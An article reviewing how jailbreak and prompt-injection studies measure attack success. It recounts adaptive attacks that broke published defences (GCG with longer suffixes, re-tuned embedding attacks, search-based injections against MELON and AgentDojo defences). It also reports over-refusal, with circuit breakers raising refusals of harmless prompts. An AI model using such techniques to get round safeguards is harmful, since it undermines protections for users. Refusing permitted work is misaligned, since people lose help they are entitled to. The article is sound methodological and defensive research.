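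Having people read a small sample of answers can catch such errors. Beyer and colleagues suggest reading about 100 for each new attack or defence. Even ten would probably have been enough for the translation attack that scored 96%, since most of the Vicuna answers that researchers read contained only a translation of the request.

Smaller biases are harder to detect. In the example with false positive rates of 5% and 15%, a random sample of 100 answers from each model would include about 80 harmless ones. The judge would wrongly flag about four of these for one model and twelve for the other, a difference only just large enough to distinguish from chance. That would be reason to read more answers, but not enough to decide a close comparison.

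The sample also has to include answers that the judge did not flag. Reading only the flagged ones can reveal false successes but not missed harm. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* drew 185 answers at random from 6,830, whatever the verdict. One of its two judges wrongly marked six safe answers as unsafe and the other seven, while each missed one unsafe answer, so most of their errors overstated harm.

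## Defences that looked stronger than they were

Adversarial logit pairing looked like a strong defence until other researchers ran much the same attack for longer. For several language model defences, the first paper reports an attack success rate close to zero, and a later one reports more than 90% against the same defence. The later attack is usually longer, better configured or better suited to the defence.

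### A rule that needs no judge

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, chose a rule that a text search can check: the model must never write "purple". They used Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat and an instruction-tuned version of the first Llama, all open 7B models. Before they were trained to follow the rule with preference optimization, the models used the word in 85% to 89% of their answers to 285 test questions that mentioned it. Afterwards, none of them used it in any of those answers.

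GCG suffixes then brought the word back in at least 96% of answers. Kim and colleagues next trained the models on GCG suffixes too, and the retrained models resisted ten new suffixes on every question. But GCG had optimized those suffixes against the models as they were before this extra training. When the researchers ran GCG on the retrained models, it succeeded on 91% of questions for the first Llama and 100% for Vicuna. Llama 2 Chat resisted the attack until they removed its chat template, after which GCG succeeded on 92% of questions.

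They also added three input defences to the models that had learned to avoid the word. The table shows the attack success rate against each defence, first with old suffixes and then with an attack adapted to that defence.

| Defence | First Llama | Vicuna | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt | 0% → 89.8% | 0% → 62.5% | 0.4% → 82.1% |
| Show the model example refusals | 100% → 100% | 0% → 93.3% | 98.2% → 100% |
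| Reject prompts made of improbable text | 0% → 100% | 0% → 93.3% | 0% → 75.8% |

The adapted attacks were simple. Some used wording that accounted for the defence, and others were new GCG runs with the defence in place. In the cleanest comparison, the defence was a system prompt that forbids the word. On Llama 2 Chat, suffixes optimized without that prompt succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 99% for suffixes optimized with it.

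These rates are weak evidence about commercial models, because each round of preference optimization took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Kim and colleagues also point out that a filter that deletes any answer containing "purple" would solve the problem completely. Nobody can write such a filter for harmful text in general. The experiment does show that a defence can score 100% against an attack and close to zero against the same algorithm run properly. Because no judge was involved, judging errors can't explain the difference.

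### How long the search had to run

GCG normally uses a 20-token suffix and 500 steps. Kim and colleagues listed the settings with which they found their suffixes:

| Model | Training | Suffix length in tokens | Steps | Starting string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama | None | 20 | 100 | Exclamation marks |
| First Llama | Avoid the word | 100 | 500 | Exclamation marks |
| First Llama | Also resist suffixes | 300 | 2,300 | Exclamation marks |
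| Vicuna | None | 20 | 50 | Exclamation marks |
| Vicuna | Avoid the word | 100 | 1,000 | Exclamation marks |
| Vicuna | Also resist suffixes | 100 | 500 | Exclamation marks |
| Llama 2 Chat | None | 50 | 100 | Exclamation marks |
| Llama 2 Chat | Avoid the word | 200 | 1,500 | Handwritten |
| Llama 2 Chat | Also resist suffixes | 200 | 3,000 | Handwritten |
| Llama 2 Chat, no template | Also resist suffixes | 300 | 1,000 | Exclamation marks |

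Kim and colleagues report that GCG needed a suffix of at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps to break the first Llama model after its defence training. A team using GCG's default settings would probably have found nothing and reported a working defence. Their table doesn't list minimum budgets. Most rows describe the single best suffix, but the "avoid the word" rows give an average step count over 30 suffixes, so Vicuna's apparent drop from 1,000 steps to 500 may not reflect a real difference.

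The starting string mattered most on Llama 2 Chat. Kim and colleagues searched by hand for prompts that made the model write the forbidden word with odd capitals, and started GCG from those. This still failed against the version trained to resist suffixes, which only produced the word with odd capitals, and that doesn't break the rule. That defence survived everything the team tried with the chat template in place, but once they removed the template, GCG broke it even from plain exclamation marks. Users of a hosted chatbot normally can't remove the template, so this break matters mainly for models that attackers can download.

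### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to stop harmful answers inside the model, whatever prompt had led to them. Their training compares the model's internal representation of a harmful text, *r*_new, with the original model's, *r*_orig, and minimizes

max(0, cos(*r*_orig, *r*_new))

The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A second term keeps the representations of harmless text close to the original. A model that starts on a harmful answer should then drift into a refusal or nonsense. The first results, on HarmBench requests, were impressive:

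| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The embedding attack changes the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens rather than the text itself. It requires the model's weights, and Zou and colleagues call it unrealistically strong, so the low rates looked especially reassuring.

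In July 2024, two other researchers found that this attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each step. They changed the optimizer and the starting point, without further tuning or extra computation. The success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. When they also sampled several answers per attack, the success rate reached 100% on both models.

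The rise to the fifties is better evidence of a badly configured attack than the step to 100%, because the number of answers stayed the same. The optimizer and the starting point changed together, so nobody can tell which contributed more to that rise. The step to 100% combined a stronger attack with a more generous scoring rule.

The original tests of circuit breakers mostly pushed the model towards an opening such as "Sure, here are instructions". Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, instead aimed for the first line of a plausible answer and found what they call a moderate vulnerability. A further attack, which chose its prompt using the model's internal activity, broke the defence easily.

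In the LessWrong discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a commenter objected that the paper had tuned the opening on one request and tested it on the same request. The researchers replied that it was only the fourth opening they had tried. Another reader argued that even a single case is informative, because a defence should be judged by its worst case. Both readers seem right, because one success shows that the defence can be broken but not how many requests would get through.

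Thompson and Sklar also found that circuit breakers raised refusals from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound suspicious. Part of the measured robustness may therefore come from the model refusing more often in general. OR-Bench exaggerates the problem for ordinary users, since the same model refused far less often on real chatbot conversations.

### Training against the attack's own target

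R2D2 is a version of Mistral 7B that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GCG succeeded against R2D2 only 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% for Mistral with circuit breakers. But PAIR succeeded against R2D2 59.9% of the time, not far below the 69.5% for ordinary Mistral. R2D2 would have ranked above circuit breakers in a test that used only GCG, but far below them in one that used only PAIR.

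Beyer and colleagues attribute the gap to what the attacks optimize for. R2D2 learned to resist attacks that try to make the model begin its answer with the test set's standard affirmative opening, but PAIR rewrites the whole prompt and relies much less on that opening.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, noticed that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts that put a suffix after the request. They used a different format and aimed for a different first word in the reply. The new format alone succeeded 90% of the time, and adding random search raised this to 100%. The same format worked less well on Llama 2 Chat, so R2D2 had a weakness of its own that a standard set of attacks could easily miss.

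Other defences may share R2D2's problem. Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request for a blog post about software and measured the loss on an answer beginning "Sure, here's a blog post". The loss was extremely high for circuit breakers and two other safety-trained models, which seem to have learned to avoid the phrase even in reply to harmless requests. They tested only one prompt, but the result suggests that an attack optimizing for "Sure, here" partly measures how strongly a model avoids those words.

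### Twelve defences, re-tested

In the largest re-test, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, choosing a method to suit each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. One method uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work. Another has a language model repeatedly revise the most promising attempts. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

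Some of the defences target jailbreaks. The original circuit breakers paper reported average attack success rates of 3.8% and 9.8%, but Nasr and colleagues reached 100%. Against RPO, an optimized protective prompt, they reached 98%. Most of the other defences target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore such instructions, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text has distracted a second model from a secret task. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time.

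AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated assistants with email, calendars and other tools. The defences tested on it were also tested against its fixed attack, a ready-made text. Each rate comes from about 80 scenarios. The last column is the share of normal tasks that the Gemini agent still completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Normal tasks completed |
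|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show that a fixed attack can reveal very little about a defence. The attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, so any defence tested this way would have shown an attack success rate of zero. On Gemini, the fixed attack does separate the defences, but it makes MELON and PIGuard look flawless. PIGuard held up best under the search, but with it the agent completed only about half as many normal tasks.

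Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, make a model no more robust. This matches the Gemini results, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a drop of nearly four standard errors if the scenarios are independent. Although that drop is too large to call no improvement, the search was run only once per scenario and varies a lot between runs, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

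The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no details of the defence and 95% of the time when it did. Most of the success therefore came from searching, which the fixed attack doesn't do.

The failure of all twelve defences doesn't show that every published defence is broken, because Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve to cover a range of techniques, not at random. They also left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because most of their attacks would be certain to fail against such defences. Those defences suit only some tasks, but their protection comes from the system's design and doesn't depend on which attack a tester runs.

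### Hundreds of people against one search

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They tested 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence with both human participants and the automated search. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries per combination.

The people had far more attempts than the search, so their success is not clear evidence of human creativity. Many participants attacked each combination, which amounts to many restarts from different starting points, while the search ran only once on each. If a fresh run had a 30% chance of breaking each of the nine combinations where the search failed, five runs would have an 83% chance of breaking any given one. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that more runs would probably help a lot.

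Individual testers' results were much closer to the search's. Of the three people who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search. A developer without access to hundreds of testers could probably close much of the gap by restarting the search.

### When the judge misreads a defended model

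A judge's errors can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the reasoning model o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Beyer and colleagues estimate from a chart that the attack success rates were 12.5% for o1 and 21.1% for Claude according to the automated judge, a gap of 2.9 standard errors. With human labels, the rates were 8% and 10%, a gap of 0.9 standard errors. The judge had overstated Claude's failure rate more than o1's. Beyer and colleagues still consider the paper's overall conclusion sound, because it also drew on larger internal tests.

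Automated tests can instead make circuit breakers look weaker than they are. Hughes and colleagues found that judges wrongly flag harmless answers more often when they come from models with this defence. This is a reason for some caution about the 100% in the embedding re-test, where the judge had several chances to be wrong because each request produced several answers.

An attack that optimizes against an automatic score can learn to exploit that score. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence that trains the model to keep instructions separate from data, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence. This became clear only from reading the attacks.

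### The defence has a seed too

Researchers who re-test a defence normally attack the weights its inventors released, which come from one training run. Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to how they fine-tuned a model caused surprisingly large differences in its safety results. Defences that work by fine-tuning are subject to the same variation, so the released weights may come from a training run that did well by chance.

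Two models with almost the same score on the main test can differ by 19 points on a closely related one. Kim and colleagues trained two versions of Vicuna that differed only in learning rate. On English questions, the first avoided the word "purple" 99.7% of the time and the second 100%. On French translations of the questions, the first avoided the French word 80.4% of the time and the second 99.3%. A learning rate is a bigger change than a seed, so this gap isn't an estimate of seed noise.

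Breaking one released model shows that this model is not robust. To find out whether the defence method is at fault, researchers would need to train the defence several times and attack each copy, which takes a lot of compute. None of the re-tests described here did this.

### What a failed attack is worth

One reproducible break refutes the claim that a defence withstands attack. How much a failed attack supports that claim depends on how likely the attack was to break a weak defence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a working attack exists. If a test would find such an attack 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5%. If the test would find it 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 44%.

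Running the attack on an undefended model, or on a defence that others have already broken, gives some idea of whether a low success rate reflects a strong defence or a weak attack. The fixed AgentDojo attack fails this check on GPT-5 Mini. Passing the check doesn't prove an attack is strong enough, since GCG with default settings passes on an undefended Llama and may still be too weak for a defended one.

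The main reply is that security doesn't have to be absolute. A commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* argued that if circuit breakers made GCG need four times as many runs per success, even with a target chosen by hand for each request, that would be a very strong result. Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested only whether each defence could be broken, and gave the attacker ample computing power, because they don't consider a few days of computing a serious barrier. They do accept that detectors help stop unsophisticated attacks.

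In the competition, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. On GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, however, the success rate rose from 1.9% without a defence to 2.4% with MELON. Different people with different skills tried each version, so neither comparison cleanly measures MELON's effect.

The total computing time for an attack also depends on whether the attacker has to repeat the search for each request. Kim and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to find a suffix, but a single suffix worked on nearly all the test questions. The search time would be a real deterrent if every question required a new suffix.

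## When two attack success rates can be compared

Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Both sets of figures describe only what happened in the test. Saying that the new jailbreak or treatment is better is also a claim about requests or patients outside the test, so it needs more support.

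They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure the quantity it is meant to estimate.

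### What each rate estimates

To check for coherence, a team has to write down what counts as a harmful answer, which wider set of requests the test set represents, what the attacker knows and may do, and how it combines several attempts into one verdict. The comparison of 392 answers per request with GCG's single answer failed this check because the two success rates did not turn attempts into a verdict in the same way.

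Papers can use the same name for different metrics. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of many attack prompts works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best prompt. If ten prompts each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first figure is 100% and the second is 10%.

Comparisons between topics often fail too. If an attack succeeds on 80% of requests about adult content and 30% of requests about crime, the model's safeguards may be weaker on adult content, or the adult content requests may be milder. The comparison would be reasonable if both sets were samples of real user requests. Even then, it would show which harm is more common in use, though the safeguards might be equally strong on both topics.

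A significance test can't detect this kind of problem. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared two attacks on Vicuna 7B with 50 requests. One has the target model reword the request, and the other, DeepInception, wraps it in a science fiction story. Rewording led by 64% to 32%, but it could collect up to 25 answers per request while DeepInception got one. When the researchers allowed both attacks five answers, rewording trailed by 50 percentage points. Both gaps are more than three standard errors wide, so either experiment alone would have looked conclusive. (The second experiment also cut the number of separate rewording searches from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.)

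Using the same procedure for both systems doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. At least one of these rankings is wrong, even though each judge applied the same procedure to both models.

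The procedures do not always have to be identical. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, but the results can still be comparable if both versions define toxic speech the same way.

### o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The 2024 OpenAI paper by Guan and colleagues shows how the size of the test set and the judge can both affect a conclusion. Its judge overstated Claude's failures more than o1's. The paper claimed that reasoning models such as o1 both gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. To support this claim against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 has to be ahead on both measures.

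Beyer and colleagues checked this on the paper's two public test sets, StrongREJECT (313 harmful requests) and XSTest (250 harmless requests that can sound harmful). They estimated the automated results by counting pixels in a chart and took the human labels from the paper's appendix. The *p*-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two models' underlying rates were equal. Researchers usually call a gap significant if *p* is below 0.05.

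| Measure | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap in points | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, automated judge | 12.5% | 21.1% | 8.6 | 0.004 |
| Attack success rate, human labels | 8% | 10% | 2 | 0.38 |
| Harmless requests refused | 7.2% | 11.2% | 4 | 0.12 |

For the first row, the pooled success rate is 16.8%, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.168 · 0.832 · (1/313 + 1/313)) ≈ 0.030

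The gap of 0.086 is 2.9 standard errors, which gives a *p* of about 0.004. With human labels on the same number of requests, the gap is not significant, so the first result came from the judge's uneven errors. A larger test set with the same judge would probably have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

With human labels, the 95% interval for the safety gap runs from Claude being 2.5 points safer to o1 being 6.5 points safer, which is too wide to show that the models are equally safe. The over-refusal result is also inconclusive, so these two tests can't establish that o1 is both safer and less prone to over-refusal.

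As Beyer and colleagues note, larger internal tests still support the original paper's findings, but outside researchers don't have those datasets and usually have to compare models on the public ones.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for choosing the size of a test in advance. If each system answers its own sample of requests once, the number needed per system is

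*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *d*²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates and *d* is the gap between them. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Near 50%, each variance term is about 0.25, so a five-point gap needs

7.85 · 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 requests per system

That is about three times the size of AdvBench. HarmBench's 400 text requests are enough to detect a gap of about ten points, and JailbreakBench's 100 requests are enough to detect a gap of about twenty. Low rates vary less, so telling 5% from 10% takes only about 430 requests per system.

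Miller uses two fictional models to illustrate the effect of the number of test questions. One model leads the other by 2.5 points on a maths test with 5,000 questions, which is a clear difference. It trails by 3.1 points on a coding test with 164 questions, but that gap could easily be chance.

### Testing both systems on the same requests

Testing both systems on the same requests usually makes a comparison more precise. Some requests are easy to break on almost any model and others are hard, so with separate samples, one system may get more of the easy ones by chance. Using the same requests mostly removes the effect of these chance differences.

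McNemar's test uses only the requests on which the two results differ. Here is an invented example with 400 requests:

| | Broken on model B | Not broken on model B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken on model A | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Not broken on model A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

The success rates are 50% and 45%. An unpaired test gives a *p* of 0.16. McNemar's test ignores the 320 requests with the same result on both models and asks whether a split of 50 to 30 is compatible with 80 fair coin flips. The standard approximation is

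*z* = (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) ≈ 2.24

which gives a *p* of about 0.025. The exact coin-flip calculation gives about 0.03. The same two success rates are therefore significant in one test and not in the other.

The gain from pairing depends on φ, the correlation between the two lists of broken requests. Pairing multiplies the number of requests needed by roughly 1 − φ. In the example, φ is 0.6, about the same as between two runs of the genetic search on Vicuna.

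| True gap near 50% | Separate requests, per system | Shared requests, φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 | 40 |
| 10 points | 390 | 160 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 630 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,900 |

Pairing makes no difference if one attack's success on a request is unrelated to the other's, and it makes the comparison less precise if each attack tends to succeed where the other fails.

A paired test needs the result for every request, and many papers publish only totals. Beyer and colleagues had only totals for o1 and Claude, so they had to use unpaired tests, although both models had answered the same requests. On XSTest, o1 refused 18 harmless requests and Claude refused 28. If Claude refused all of o1's 18 plus ten others, McNemar's exact test gives a *p* of about 0.002. If the two lists don't overlap at all, it gives about 0.2. The over-refusal result might have been conclusive if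 the paper had published both lists. In the human labels, the gap is only about six requests, which would be significant only if every request that succeeded against o1 also succeeded against Claude, and that is unlikely.

Later guidance mostly concerns small samples and repeated testing. Miller's error bars assume that averages follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found in simulations that 95% intervals based on this assumption contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and were less reliable with fewer. For two models tested on the same questions, the paper recommends a Bayesian method that allows for the correlation between their results. This method also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which a *p*-value doesn't.

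NIST recommends considering mixed models, which jointly estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. Alotaibi and Ahmed used such a model to separate easy behaviours from hard ones. In NIST's tests on 22 language models, mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they required more assumptions.

Testing many pairs also makes false positives more likely. With 30 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 79% chance that at least one has a *p* below 0.05. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, has a table with 30 combinations and doesn't correct for their number, but it treats the highlighted results as descriptive. *PACE* (2026), a study of a safeguard for AI agents, specifies an exact McNemar test with a Holm correction, which compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05/*m*, the next smallest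 with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

### Why more seeds can't replace more requests

Running each request many times can only partly make up for having few requests. It averages out differences between runs but not the luck of which requests are in the test set, as the figures for the genetic search on Vicuna showed. Miller gives an example in which the chance of success is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. With that spread, unlimited runs on 100 requests would be only as precise as one run on each of 300.

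The same limit applies to comparisons. Suppose two models answer the same 198 requests, with difficulty spread as before and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' chances of success on each request. With one answer each, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is about 13 points. Ten answers each reduce this to about seven points, and unlimited answers to just under six. Miller's figures for one and ten answers are 13.2 and 7.5 points, apparently because the paper mistakenly reduces the variance between questions by a third, when a correlation of 0.5 halves it here.

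Greedy decoding removes nearly all the variation between runs, but it doesn't avoid the problem. In the same example, it rounds each request's chance of success to 0% or 100%. This triples the variance between requests, and more runs can't reduce that variance. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

Testing on more requests can't always replace running more seeds. If GCG produces one universal suffix for the whole test set, every result depends on the same search. A lucky suffix could beat another attack's suffix on 1,000 requests with a tiny *p*-value, and a new seed could then reverse the result, because the test compared only those two suffixes and not the attacks in general.

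To compare the attacks, the team has to treat each search as one observation. In the replication by Meade and colleagues, the success rate on new requests to Llama 2 7B Chat varied between searches with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If two attacks vary that much and the team runs five searches with each, the difference between their average success rates has a standard error of nearly 13 points, however many requests the team tests.

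Related requests also provide less information than independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. A jailbreak test set that includes each harmful request in ten wordings needs the same adjustment.

### How the best of five seeds inflates a result

If success rates across runs follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 0.85 for the best of three and 1.54 for the best of ten. For an attack that averages 40% with a standard deviation of four points, the best of five runs would typically be about 45%.

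Running one attack with more seeds and reporting its best result can make it look better than an equally good attack. Suppose a team runs its new attack with five seeds and an equally good older attack with one. The best of the six runs is equally likely to be any of them, so the new attack has a five-in-six chance of coming out ahead. Taking the best of five for both attacks removes this advantage only if their results vary equally. Otherwise, it favours the less consistent attack.

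Choosing the best run is legitimate if the team then tests it on new requests. A universal suffix that does best on 50 requests may really be better than the others, and its success rate on another 200 is a fair estimate of how well it works. Its rate on the original 50 is not a fair estimate, because the team chose the suffix partly for its luck on those requests.

### Mean or worst case

The mean success rate over seeds is the right summary for comparing methods. It estimates what someone who runs the attack once can expect, and it doesn't rise just because a team did more runs. Papers should also report the spread between runs, since an attack that succeeds on 50% of requests every time is different from one that alternates between 0% and 100%.

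A claim that a model is safe should be judged by the worst case, because an attacker can repeat a failed attack and needs only one success. If the attacker can reuse a single prompt, the worst case is the success rate of the best prompt found. If each request needs its own search, the worst case is the share of requests broken in at least one run. Both figures rise with the number of runs, so they mean little unless the report gives that number. More runs also give the judge more chances to mark a failed attack as a success, so the successes need checking.

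The same distinction applies to defences. Someone proposing a training method should report the mean over several trained models, because other people who use the method will get new random draws. A developer who trains five models and releases the safest needs that model's attack success rate, measured again on requests not used to choose it.

The mean attack success rate is harder to interpret when runs differ in settings as well as seeds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes reporting the mean, the best result and the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting. The paper tests PAIR and bijection learning, which teaches the target model a letter-substitution code and then sends the request in that code. Each test used 100 HarmBench requests.

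| Attack and target | Settings | Mean | Best setting | Broken by any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The last column supports their main point that the best setting alone can miss many vulnerable requests. But part of the increase comes from making more attempts. Repeating PAIR's best setting several times would probably also have succeeded on more than 69% of the requests.

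The mean is less informative because it depends on which settings the researchers included. On Mistral 7B, six of the 36 bijection settings left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request wasn't in code. These six averaged a 66% attack success rate, while the 30 coded settings averaged 6%. Adding more coded settings would lower the mean without making the model safer. Averaging over seeds makes sense because they are random, but an attacker chooses the settings and has no reason to choose ones that work poorly.

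### When a small test is enough

Beyer and colleagues also present the case against requiring large tests. Attacks on language models are expensive, so requiring thousands of requests would exclude many university groups and slow down everyone else. Small tests are enough to detect large effects. Andriushchenko and colleagues used only 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model can reach very high success rates. If an attack succeeds on all 50, the 95% interval for its success rate starts at 93%, which is enough to refute a claim that the model is robust. Telling a 30% success rate from a 70% one takes only about 21 requests per system.

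Choosing questions carefully can also make a small test more informative. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which 100 well-chosen questions closely approximated models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with over 15,000 questions. It is less clear that this would work for jailbreaks, because a new attack or defence can change which requests are hard.

They also argue that rankings can be right even when the scores are imprecise. Image generation advanced quickly despite flawed metrics, and improvements developed on one image dataset have often carried over to others. Tests by Monteuuis and colleagues give some support for this in red teaming, since new seeds changed success rates by up to 20 points without changing which attacks ranked higher. If two systems have true success rates near 50% and five points apart, testing each with 100 separate requests will put the better one ahead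 about three times in four. That is reliable enough to help decide what to study next, but not to claim that one system is safer.

The danger is greater if researchers publish only significant results. In the same test, a measured gap has to reach about 14 points to be significant. If the true gap is five points, the measured gap would reach that threshold only about one time in ten, and the published gaps would average about 17 points, more than three times the true one.

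Repeated studies tend to correct a ranking error caused by random noise, but they won't correct one caused by a systematic difference that every study shares, such as a judge that is harsher on one model.

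## What developers and testing bodies report

Developers publish red-teaming results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) is a detailed example. It came out in September 2026, ten weeks before the company announced the next version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table gives the card's results from four prompt injection tests of Fable 5.1 without the filters Anthropic builds against such attacks.

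| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Attacks | Judge | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 | 1, 10 or 15 | 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions | Not named | 0.1% (1.0% within 15 attempts) | Not given |
| Coding | 40 | 200 | Attacking model trained on the same scenarios | Not named | 9.26% | 31 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | Attacking model optimized on the same scenarios | Not named | 0.07% | 2 |
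| Browser | 110 | 10 | Attacks found by testing Claude Opus 4.7 | Program that checks the outcome | 2.64% | 10 |

Anthropic reports that the model's extended thinking was on but gives no temperature for these tests. The tables for coding, computer use and browsers have no confidence intervals, although Anthropic warns in the captions that the rankings ignore the margin of error. Anthropic gives margins of error elsewhere in the card, such as ±5 points on a test about elections.

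Readers can calculate some of the missing intervals from the counts. The benchmark's 0.1% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 0.02% to 0.16% if the runs are independent. In the computer-use test, two of 2,800 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, each in a separate scenario, while Claude Opus 5 had five successful attacks, all in one scenario. Which model looks safer therefore depends on whether one counts successful attempts or affected scenarios. Anthropic rightly treats the difference in successful attempts as noise, since seven successes would split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time by chance.

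The card also contains some incidental evidence of variation between runs. Anthropic's probes flag suspicious text before the model acts on it, so they shouldn't help an attacker. But in the coding test of Claude Sonnet 5 without thinking, the attacker broke four scenarios with the probes off and seven with them on, and successful attempts rose from about 12 to 16 out of 8,000. The difference is most likely due to chance.

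### A stronger attacker reverses the ranking

The coding test uses Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained the attacking model on the 40 scenarios with earlier Claude models as targets, then ran it unchanged against the new models. Gray Swan later trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking on.

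| Target model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked much more robust than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but much less robust against the stronger one. More attempts with the first attacker would have given a more precise estimate of its success rate on Opus 5, but would not have revealed this reversal. The stronger attacker is also a single trained model, and training another could change the results again.

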